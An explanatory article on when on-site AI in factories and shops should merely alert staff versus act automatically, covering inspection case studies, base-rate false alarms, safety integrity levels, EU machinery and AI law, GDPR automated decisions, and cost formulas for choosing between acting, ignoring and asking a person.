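# When factory and shop AI should only alert staff, and when it may act by itself

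## What on-site AI detects and how much it can be allowed to do

Edge AI runs on a device at the site, such as a camera, a machine controller or a small server, rather than in a distant data centre. Factories use it to find scratches, cracks and missing parts, and to detect early signs that a machine is failing. Shops use it to notice goods that a customer has not scanned, and some use it to compare faces with a list of wanted people. In each case, someone has to decide beforehand what the system may do when it detects something. It could log the detection, message an employee, or discard a part without asking anyone.

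Two installations show the range of what on-site AI detects. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station in series production at Bosch Limited in India that photographs car fuel injector needles and sorts good ones from bad. The American grocer Kroger watches its self-checkouts with cameras, and according to Chain Store Age's *Kroger rolls out visual AI-based self-checkout*, each server it is installing can analyse video from up to 20 of them in real time.

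### From the camera to the action

At the Bosch station, a motor turns each needle through a full circle in 18 steps. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs production machinery, synchronizes two cameras with the motor. One photographs the seat, where the needle has to seal, and the other photographs the shaft, giving 36 images per needle.

One model searches the seat images for eight kinds of defect. For every suspicious mark, it returns an outline, a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards marks that score below a threshold of 0.50 and treats the rest as detections.

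After a detection, the software applies ten fixed rules, which Bosch took from its existing quality standards, to decide whether to reject the needle. It ignores marks of 8 by 8 pixels or less. On most of the sealing region it tolerates marks up to 28 by 28 pixels, but close to the critical sealing line it tolerates only one mark, which must be smaller than 18 by 18 pixels. More than five tolerable marks in one image count as a defect. A second model sorts the shaft images into good and bad, and three bad images are enough to reject the part. The result is a single verdict, OK or not OK.

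The rules prevented most false rejections when Krishnaraj and Chopade ran the same model outputs with and without them on 380 needles, 104 of them defective. Both versions caught all 104. Without the rules, any detection in any image meant rejection, and the station rejected 57.6% of the good needles. With them, it rejected 10.9%. The seat model is rather weak on single images. In a separate test, it found only 37% of the marked defects, and 47% of its detections were wrong. Turning the needle makes up for the misses, because a scratch that glare hides at one angle may show at the next. But each of the 18 views also adds a chance of a false detection. If errors in different views were independent, a false detection in just under 5% of the seat images would be enough to reject 57.6% of good needles.

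In the last step, the system sends a message or triggers an actuator, a device that does something physical, such as a gate that pushes a part off the line. The same result from the model can light a lamp or move the gate. Whoever installs the system chooses the response separately from the model, and can change it later without retraining the model.

At a checkout, the same chain starts with a model that follows the shopper's hands and each item's path past the scanner, looking for departures from a normal scan, as Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations* explains. At Kroger, the system first prompts the shopper on screen to scan the item again, and it alerts an employee through a mobile device only if that fails. The British chain Morrisons plans a comparable system in 200 stores that checks transactions and does not use facial recognition,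 according to RFID Journal's *Morrisons, Everseen Use AI to Improve Customer Experience at Self-Checkout* (2026). In systems that do match faces, the score measures similarity. The prototype in *TriCloudEdge* (2026) compares a visitor's face with every entry in a database, scores each one, and can trigger an actuator when it recognises someone.

### Why the model runs on site

*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives three general reasons for running a model near its data: quick response, privacy, and the ability to work without a connection. All three apply in factories and shops, though their importance varies from site to site.

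Speed matters most when the item being inspected is moving. The system in *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi* (2026) runs on a small hobbyist computer with a plug-in AI chip, and takes 70 to 90 milliseconds from the camera's exposure to the result on the screen. On a belt moving at one metre per second, an item travels 7 to 9 centimetres in that time, so a gate just downstream can still catch it. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of about half a second at Silverline, a maker of kitchen appliances in Turkey. The model took a quarter of a second and network transfer took the rest, even though the server stood beside the inspection cell. An item on the same belt would travel half a metre in that time, but the delay does no harm at Silverline because the cooker hood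 stands still during inspection and the result goes to a human operator.

Intel, which sells hardware for these systems, says checkout models that run in the store keep working through a network outage, save on bandwidth and cloud fees, and can use sharper video because it doesn't have to be compressed and sent to a remote server. The conveyor system sends only alerts and their accompanying data over the network.

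Processing data on site does protect privacy, but the benefit is easy to overstate. An image of a face that never leaves the building cannot leak from a cloud account. However, the *TriCloudEdge* prototype sends a face to the cloud when the local server fails to identify it. A buyer who wants the data to stay in the shop therefore needs to ask what happens to cases the local model cannot resolve.

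Running the model on site removes the delay that would otherwise rule out many automatic actions. It also means that during an outage, the camera, model and gate may all keep working while a message to a supervisor in another building does not arrive. A system that waits for human approval therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

### Five degrees of permission

What a system may do with a detection falls into five degrees. The table gives hypothetical settings for the two examples.

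| Degree | What the system does | Injector needle | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Stores the detection and tells nobody at the time | Logs the mark for engineers to study later | Logs a suspected missed scan |
| Flag | Tells a person, with no other effect | Lights a lamp while the needle moves on | Messages an employee while the shopper goes on to pay |
| Confirm-first action | Proposes an action and carries it out only after a person agrees | Asks an inspector to approve rejection | Asks an employee to approve a freeze |
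| Action with veto | Acts unless a person cancels within a set time | Rejects the needle after ten seconds | Freezes the checkout after ten seconds |
| Automatic action | Acts without waiting for anyone | Rejects the needle at once | Freezes the checkout at once |

This scale does not cover safety interlocks, which are separately engineered mechanisms that bring a machine to a safe state when a set condition occurs. Silverline's emergency stop, for instance, runs through its own safety controller and does not depend on the AI.

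The idea of grading automation this way comes from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person on the surface and a computer on a remote vehicle should divide steering and handling objects between them. Their scale has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and decides whether to tell anyone. Confirm-first action corresponds to level 5 and action with veto to level 6. The top four levels are all automatic action and differ mainly in how much the computer tells the human.

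A single scale, however, doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree. Silverline's cell automates the first two almost completely, since a robot arm carries the camera over the hood and a model marks the suspicious regions, but the operator decides whether to accept or reject. A buyer therefore learns more by asking how automated each function is than by asking about the system as a whole. Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design primarily by its effect on the performance of the people who work with it, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its actions.

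The sharpest break in the table is between confirm-first action and action with veto. Either might be marketed as having a "human in the loop", but they differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If an inspector is busy, distracted or at lunch, a confirm-first system takes no action, while a system with a veto goes ahead. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) describes the approving role, in which the system recommends and the operator keeps the authority to evaluate and execute. A person who holds a veto, or who only watches automatic actions, is a supervisor. That job is much older than edge AI, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes it as one of heavy responsibility with almost nothing to do.

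CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop. Their reason is that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before the operator notices. The advice was written for sites such as power stations and waterworks, where an error can do much more harm than wrongly rejecting a needle in a factory. The same reasoning applies to factories and shops only where an error can grow faster than a person can react.

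Letting a part or a customer through is also a decision. When the Bosch station returns OK, the needle goes on towards an engine. When a checkout camera detects nothing, the shopper pays and leaves. The German supermarket EDEKA Paschmann has a camera that checks the age of customers who buy alcohol, according to Retail Systems' *EDEKA Paschmann rolls out AI at self-checkout to tackle errors*. If such a camera may pass an adult without calling staff, it has permission to act automatically, even though it only lets the sale continue.

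A system that officially only flags defects can still, in effect, approve whatever it doesn't flag. Ünal and colleagues accepted a defect detector with about 85% accuracy because the operator verifies every region it flags. That protects against false detections but does much less about defects the model misses, since the system is meant to spare the operator from scanning every surface, and operators looked at the component 82% less often. The plan in *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) goes further and moves inspectors from scanning every metre of carpet to judging flagged cases, so unflagged carpet passes without human inspection.

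### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Such a system can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a detection when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a real event that the system does not detect. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, because the system discards more harmless marks along with some real defects that scored low. No threshold eliminates both errors unless every real defect scores higher than every harmless mark.

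Precision is the share of detections that are real. It answers what an employee holding an alert wants to know, namely how likely this one is to be true. It depends on the model and also on how common the event is. If a share *p* of all items is defective, the system catches a share *c* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of good items, then

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts a day, 10 of them defective. Its inspection system catches 99% of defects and flags 1% of good parts.

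| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Good parts | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

The system produces about 1,010 detections a day, of which about 10 are real, so its precision is about 1%. The model is working properly, but good parts outnumber bad ones 10,000 to 1, so false alarms on a small share of the good parts far outnumber correct detections of nearly all the bad ones. For half of the detections to be real, the system could flag only about one good part in 10,000, a hundredth of its current false alarm rate.

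Of the nearly 99,000 parts the system clears each day, about one every ten days is defective. The system is therefore almost never wrong when it clears a part, even though most of the parts it flags are good. Whether either error rate is tolerable depends on what happens after the error. Rechecking a thousand good parts takes some labour, but stopping the line for each one would halt production. One defective part every ten days might be a nuisance in a toy but catastrophic in a brake.

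*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) likewise argues that because car collisions are rare, even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of crashes that were not going to happen. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real events.

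Test results can hide a false-alarm problem when defects are more common in the test than on the production line. In the Bosch trial, 27% of the needles were defective, and the figures imply that about 78% of the needles the station rejected were defective. If only 10 needles in 100,000 were defective and the error rates stayed the same, the station would reject nearly 11,000 good needles a day, and fewer than 0.1% of its rejects would be defective. The station caught all 104 defective needles in the trial, but a sample of that size is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. A buyer should ask how common defects were in the vendor's test and recalculate the share of false alarms using the defect rate on the buyer's own line.

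A second check can greatly improve precision. If another inspection with the same error rates examined only the 1,010 flagged parts, it would keep about 10 bad ones and 10 good ones, raising precision from 1% to about 50%. An improvement this large requires the two checks to make unrelated mistakes. At Silverline, the detector repeatedly mistook backlit button icons on white hoods for defects, and it would probably make the same mistake with a second photograph. A person would recognise a button, but would have to look at about 1,010 parts a day to find 10 bad ones. That workload could lead to alert fatigue, a decline in attention caused by too many alerts or too many false ones.

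## What safety engineering and the law already decide

Safety standards and the law limit which of the five degrees of permission a buyer can choose for some detections. If a failure could injure someone, safety standards allow only equipment of proven reliability to take the protective action, and it is seldom possible to prove that a learned model is reliable enough. If a detection concerns a person, the law may require someone to review the decision. Neither limit applies to most of what edge AI detects, including scratched needles and unscanned groceries.

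### Safety interlocks and integrity levels

On a press with a hinged guard, a switch cuts power to the drive when the guard is open, whether or not anyone's hand is inside. Cardboard balers in supermarkets work the same way. Engineers call such a device an interlock, and the job it does a safety function. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, covers how to specify, build and test these functions. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries, and ISO 13849 covers the control systems of machinery, including presses, conveyors and robots.

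IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level sets a range for dangerous failures, meaning those that leave people unprotected. For a function used no more than once a year, such as a valve that relieves an overfilled tank, the range applies to the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function in frequent use, such as the switch on a guard that operators open every few minutes, the range applies to the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

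| Level | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

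The required level depends on the risk. Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The interlock may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002, which falls in the SIL 2 range. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, a to e. The choice among them depends on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Level d covers the same range of hourly failure rates as SIL 2, and level e the same as SIL 3.

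To claim a level, the designer must show that the system has a low failure rate and that the team specified, wrote and tested the software by methods strict enough to keep mistakes out. Relays wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure, but software does not wear out. A mistake in it is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

### Why a learned model struggles to qualify

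Testing alone can support only modest claims. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure probability is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A person detector that passed 104 tests in a row, matching the Bosch station's clean run, would therefore fall within SIL 1. SIL 2 would take about 300 passes in a row, and SIL 3 about 3,000. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 340 years on one machine.

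The tests also have to resemble the situations where the function will be needed. A person near a robot may be kneeling, carrying a box or half hidden by a pallet, and nobody can list every case in advance. An engineer can calculate the failure rate of a conventional guard switch from the known rates of its parts and check its logic line by line against the specification. A neural network has millions of learned numbers, and none of them corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

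Engineers usually guard against an unreliable part by adding a second one, which works for relays because two rarely weld shut at the same moment. Duplicating an AI model helps less, because both copies make the same mistake on the same image. Retraining the model may also make it fail where it used to succeed, so test results from the old version don't prove that the new one works.

Nobody can yet demonstrate how well a model would protect people, but that does not mean it would protect them worse than a switch. A camera might detect someone who has already stepped past a light curtain, which senses only a broken beam. Certified 3D safety cameras exist, but they typically measure the distance to whatever enters a zone and do not need to be trained to recognize people.

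A human reviewer doesn't meet these targets either. When engineers calculate risk in process plants, they commonly assume that an operator who receives an alarm will fail to prevent the accident at least one time in ten. Asking a person to confirm the model's decision to stop therefore can't replace an interlock, and it adds delay.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, sorts these cases but sets no requirements. It puts AI technology in Class I if existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it. Class II technology needs additional methods where those standards fall short, and for Class III no adequate set of methods is known. The report also grades how a system uses AI. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, engineers use AI only while developing that system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can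 still affect it, and level D covers AI kept separate so that it cannot affect the safety function.

A model that recognises people and stops a robot is at level A. One that sets the robot's speed is at level C, since a faster robot may need the interlock more often. A model that only sorts needles is at level D, provided the guards around the sorting gate work without it. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A supplier that claims to follow it should say which part and edition, since drafts have circulated.

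### A model that can stop the machine but not start it

The common solution gives the model power in one direction only. The machine may run only if

guard closed AND emergency stop released AND no stop request from the model.

A separate safety controller checks the first two conditions and cuts the power itself. The model's request passes through the ordinary controller, so the model cannot make the machine run with the guard open. If the model requests a stop by mistake, the factory loses some production. If it misses a person, the guard and the emergency stop still protect that person as they did before anyone installed the model.

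European law supports this design. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, stop controls take priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if that creates no hazard. The regulation also requires that a lost network connection create no hazard, so a machine's safety cannot depend on a message reaching a supervisor.

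The arrangement protects people only while the other safeguards stay in place. If a factory removes a fence because a camera now monitors the area, the model becomes the safety function and needs the proof it lacked before. A safety engineer also should not count much on the model's help. Under IEC 61511, a process plant can credit its ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. The stop itself must also be safe, and in some processes it isn't. An oven conveyor that halts with food inside can start a fire, and false stops cost money even when they cause no harm.

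### What the cyber security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. Their reasons for limiting AI's active control include the risk of unseen escalation and the risk that an AI system may not respond within the strict times that industrial control requires. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from a different sensor to trigger human intervention. For instance, if an AI system were about to raise a pump's speed based on vibration data, a high temperature reading could hold the change until an engineer had looked at it.

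The agencies also advise operators to decide in advance how poor an AI system's output must become for the plant to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control works only if someone can still do the job by hand, and the guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills. A plant that plans to fall back on human inspectors therefore has to keep some of them in practice.

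The agencies advise comparing false positives with the base rate of real events, for safety as well as economic reasons. False alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, who may then make mistakes. To help investigators afterwards, the agencies also recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from any human or machine account. In a factory, the log would show whether the model or an operator stopped the line.

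According to the guidance, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies place these models mainly in business systems, where they work on data exported from the plant.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no failure data to show how much risk a human in the loop removes. It does not rule out all automatic action, since its list of uses includes small pre-trained models in local controllers that detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. For an ordinary factory, the most useful parts are probably the fallback threshold and the contract terms, such as a right to switch off AI features and a requirement that the vendor disclose evidence that the AI can act wrongly.

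### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, remains in force until then. The regulation mainly binds manufacturers, but a company also counts as a manufacturer if it builds a machine for its own use or substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. A factory that fits a powerful AI-controlled pusher to an old conveyor could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties.

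An outside body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and such systems when they are built into a machine. Presence detectors without self-evolving behaviour, such as ordinary light curtains, are in a less strict category. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), products in that category need an outside assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied the harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply.

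Most industrial models stop learning before they leave the factory, and it is disputed whether "self-evolving" includes them. Intertek (2025), which sells certification and so gains from a broad reading, argues that it can, because the term depends on whether training gave the system a capacity to adapt its behaviour, not on when it learned. Gowling WLG goes further and expects compulsory certification for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrow reading, since it requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and mentions a "learning phase". A buyer of a person-detecting safety system should ask the manufacturer for its position in writing, along with any certificate.

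In *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked the European Commission to delay the assessment rules for machine-learning safety systems by at least 24 months. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the regulation contain no such delay.

The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even during learning. Where software performs a safety function in such a machine, the system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Under a general design principle, manufacturers should also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against any design that depends on a worker watching a screen all day for a rare mistake.

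A model that sorts needles has no safety function, so the special assessment does not apply to it. But the gate it moves is machinery, and errors in the control logic must not create a hazard. The model may misjudge a needle, as long as the mistake cannot make the gate injure anyone. A checkout camera that looks for missed scans has no safety function either.

Great Britain has its own machinery rules, from 2008, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gave British ministers power to align product rules with EU law. In February 2026 the government responded to evidence it had gathered on the new EU regulation, and Gowling WLG read the response as a sign of significant changes. A manufacturer that sells in both markets has to meet the EU requirements in any case.

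### The EU AI Act and its delay

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing the system at their workplace.

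Neither article applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include face matching. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, for example as a safety component.

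Besides changing the date, the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act under which Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 on human oversight but not Article 26 on the duties of users. A factory that buys a machine with an AI safety component may therefore get one designed for human oversight but have no duty under the AI Act to assign staff to oversee it. Workplace safety law still requires the employer to provide safe equipment and train people to use it.

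Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that the change leaves workers in limbo for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The Machinery Regulation does lack equivalents to some of the AI Act's rules, such as those on the quality of training data. But even if machinery had not been moved, the delay would have kept the AI Act's rules for such products from applying until August 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require safety records for self-evolving systems, so the forklift's missing record would be lawful only if its model did not count as self-evolving. The dispute over whether fixed models count therefore matters for accident investigations as well as for certification.

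The Digital Omnibus also made clear that AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of quality control, automation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That takes most visual inspection out of the high-risk category. A model that predicts bearing wear to save on repairs is not a safety component, but one that shuts down a compressor before it bursts probably is.

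Brake-part inspection is harder to classify. A missed crack could kill someone, but the inspection camera is part of the production line, not the car. Even a safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to requires third-party assessment. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission consulted on draft guidance in May and June 2026. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts for this purpose, so a manufacturer can't simply reuse its classification under machinery law.

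In shops, the Act applies mainly to face matching. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which includes comparing passing shoppers with a database of wanted people's faces. Under Article 14, a shop may not act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so the system may not act by itself. A shop with one guard on duty could receive the alert but would need a second trained person, perhaps in a remote control room, to verify the match before acting on it.

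That rule may not apply to existing installations for years. If a type and model of system was on the EU market before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Identical new units may also be sold without meeting those duties. A buyer who wants two-person checks should require them in the contract rather than wait for the law.

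A camera that detects missed scans without identifying anyone is not on the Annex III list. The status of age-checking cameras is less certain, because the list includes systems that use biometric data to infer protected characteristics, and age is one under EU equality law. The list also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a factory camera bought to find defects could come under it if managers began using its records to rate the people on the line.

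Two parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Every organisation that uses AI must also take measures to help its staff understand the technology, though since July 2026 it has not had to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

### Automated decisions about people

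Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article in a separate bill, so buyers should check the current text.

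The article does not apply when a system rejects a needle, because it protects only people. A checkout that pauses for a minute until an employee arrives probably does not affect a shopper significantly. A system that barred the shopper from every branch of the chain, or automatically cut a worker's pay, might well have a significant effect.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person reviews it. European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a face match that guards always follow could count as an automated decision, even if the system officially only sends an alert. A confirm-first design is legally safer if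 the records include cases where reviewers disagreed with the system.

The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The earlier, stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. A British shop therefore has more freedom to automate a decision based on a missed scan than one based on facial recognition.

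In the EU and the UK, face matching also needs a legal basis for processing biometric data, no matter how many people check the result. Elsewhere, regulators have examined it under general consumer or privacy law, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and New Zealand's privacy commissioner did in an inquiry into a supermarket trial.

The table shows how the main rules apply to typical systems.

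| System | EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR Article 22 and its UK equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that rejects scratched parts | Covers the moving gate; the model is not a safety component | No | No |
| Model that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes, with outside assessment if self-evolving | Not directly; oversight requirements due through machinery law by August 2028 | No |
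| Camera that rates workers' performance | No | Yes, from December 2027 | If the rating alone decides something significant, such as pay |
| Missed-scan camera that identifies nobody | No | No | Only if it uses personal data and affects the shopper significantly |
| Face matching against a list of wanted people | No | Yes, from December 2027, with two people confirming each match | If the match alone leads to something significant, such as a ban |

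## Choosing between an alert and an action for each detection

For most of what edge AI detects, safety standards and the law leave the degree of permission to the buyer. The buyer has to choose it separately for each kind of detection, because one camera may watch for scratches, which can wait, and for jams, which can wreck a machine in seconds. Five questions decide most cases:

1. How long is there before harm occurs, and can a person respond in that time?
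2. What does a wrong action cost, and what does a missed event cost?
3. Is the action reversible?
4. Who bears the cost of an error?
5. Does the person have information that the model lacks?

The two costs go into a simple formula. The other answers change its figures and sometimes show that a formula is the wrong tool.

### Time, reversibility and information

The time available runs from the detection to the last moment when an action would still help. In that time, a person has to notice the alert, work out what is wrong and do something about it, and then the machine has to respond. If a gate sits two metres past the camera on a belt moving at one metre per second, there are only two seconds for all of this, so only an automatic action can work. A worn bearing may leave a week for someone to respond to an alert.

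Process engineers commonly assume that operators fail one time in ten, but that rate applies only under good conditions. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, requires clear indications, training, more than 20 minutes to respond, and someone who is always watching the process. If any of these conditions is not met, the paper's method assumes that the operator will fail. One company it cites does not count on any alarm that leaves less than 10 minutes to respond. These figures are deliberately cautious, and an employee can clear a jammed conveyor much faster. A factory can find its own figure by timing staff from the alert to the finished response, including on the night shift, and should plan around the slow responses rather than the average.

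An alert is also useless if the recipient can't do anything about it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as a single safety function. A phone message to someone with no stop button within reach would be incomplete by that standard. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector, advises against raising an alarm if nobody can define the response to it. The system can record such detections instead.

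A reversible action can sometimes give staff the time they need to check a detection. At one plant, AI inspects anodes, a kind of electrode, as they leave a furnace, and redirects unsuitable ones before they go through another 25 production steps. A technologist at the computer maker HPE describes the case in Manufacturing Today's *Industrial AI is becoming hybrid by design* and says this can save millions of dollars, though the article gives no error rates. Someone can examine a redirected anode later and send it back if it is suitable. Scrapping it immediately would avoid the same 25 steps but make every false alarm permanent.

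In general, the system should automate the smallest action that prevents the harm and leave the irreversible part to a person. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a similar rule for office software, which is to prefer doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is uncertain. In a factory, that could mean slowing a line instead of stopping it.

A reviewer who sees only the image the model used may have little to add. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. Classifiers using camera images identified the cause at most 55% of the time, while one using the robot's force sensors did so 99% of the time. For a fault like this, a factory should add a sensor before it adds a reviewer. A reviewer contributes more when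 they can pick up the part or hear the machine, or when they know that a technician is working on it.

The costs of different errors often fall on different people. A production manager answers for needless stops and a quality manager for defects that reach customers, so either one alone would probably set the threshold to suit their own targets. They should agree on both costs. When an error harms someone outside the company, such as a shopper, the cost may not appear in the company's accounts.

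### When acting beats ignoring

Let *p* be the probability that a given detection is real. (In the earlier formula for precision, *p* was the share of all items that are defective.) Let *F* be the extra cost of a false action, and *M* the extra cost of a miss, each compared with the correct response. If a broken tool costs $3,000 when the press stops in time and $53,000 when it doesn't, then *M* is $50,000, because the factory loses the first $3,000 either way.

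Acting is a mistake only if nothing is wrong, so it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Ignoring the detection is a mistake only if the event is real, so it costs *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

This is a case of the general rule that a classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

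Suppose a needless stop of the press costs $2,000 in lost production. The threshold is then 2,000 / 52,000, or 3.8%. If 20% of such detections are real, stopping costs an average of $1,600 per detection and ignoring them costs $10,000. The press should stop even though four stops in five are needless. The factory doesn't need to know *M* precisely, since stopping is better as long as a miss costs more than $8,000.

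Low precision therefore doesn't rule out automatic action. In the earlier example of 100,000 parts a day, only 1% of the flagged parts were defective. If rejecting a good part costs $2 and shipping a bad one costs $500, the threshold is 0.4%, and the system should reject every part it flags. It would waste about $2,000 worth of good parts a day to avoid about $5,000 in losses. If the system instead stopped the line, and each stop cost $2,000, the threshold would be 80%, and it should not stop the line for any flagged part.

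The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so it is unreliable when a single loss could bankrupt the company. A risk of injury requires a safety interlock.

### When asking a person is worth it

Asking a person adds four costs. A review costs *R* in staff time. A real event does harm *D* while the system waits for an answer. The reviewer fails to confirm a share *a* of real events and wrongly confirms a share *b* of false alarms. The average cost of asking is then

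*R* + *pD* + *paM* + (1 − *p*)*bF*.

The table compares the options for the press when *p* is 20%, each review costs $10, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the event is real.

| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.2 × $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Act | 0.8 × $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Ask | $10 + (0.2 × 0.1 × $50,000) + (0.8 × 0.1 × $2,000) + 0.2*D* | $1,170 + 0.2*D* |

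Asking a reviewer first saves $430 per detection, before counting the harm from delay. Since 20% of detections are real events, asking is the cheapest choice only if delay causes less than $430 / 0.2, or $2,150, of harm per real event. If a broken tool did $1,000 of damage a minute, the reviewer would have just over two minutes to respond.

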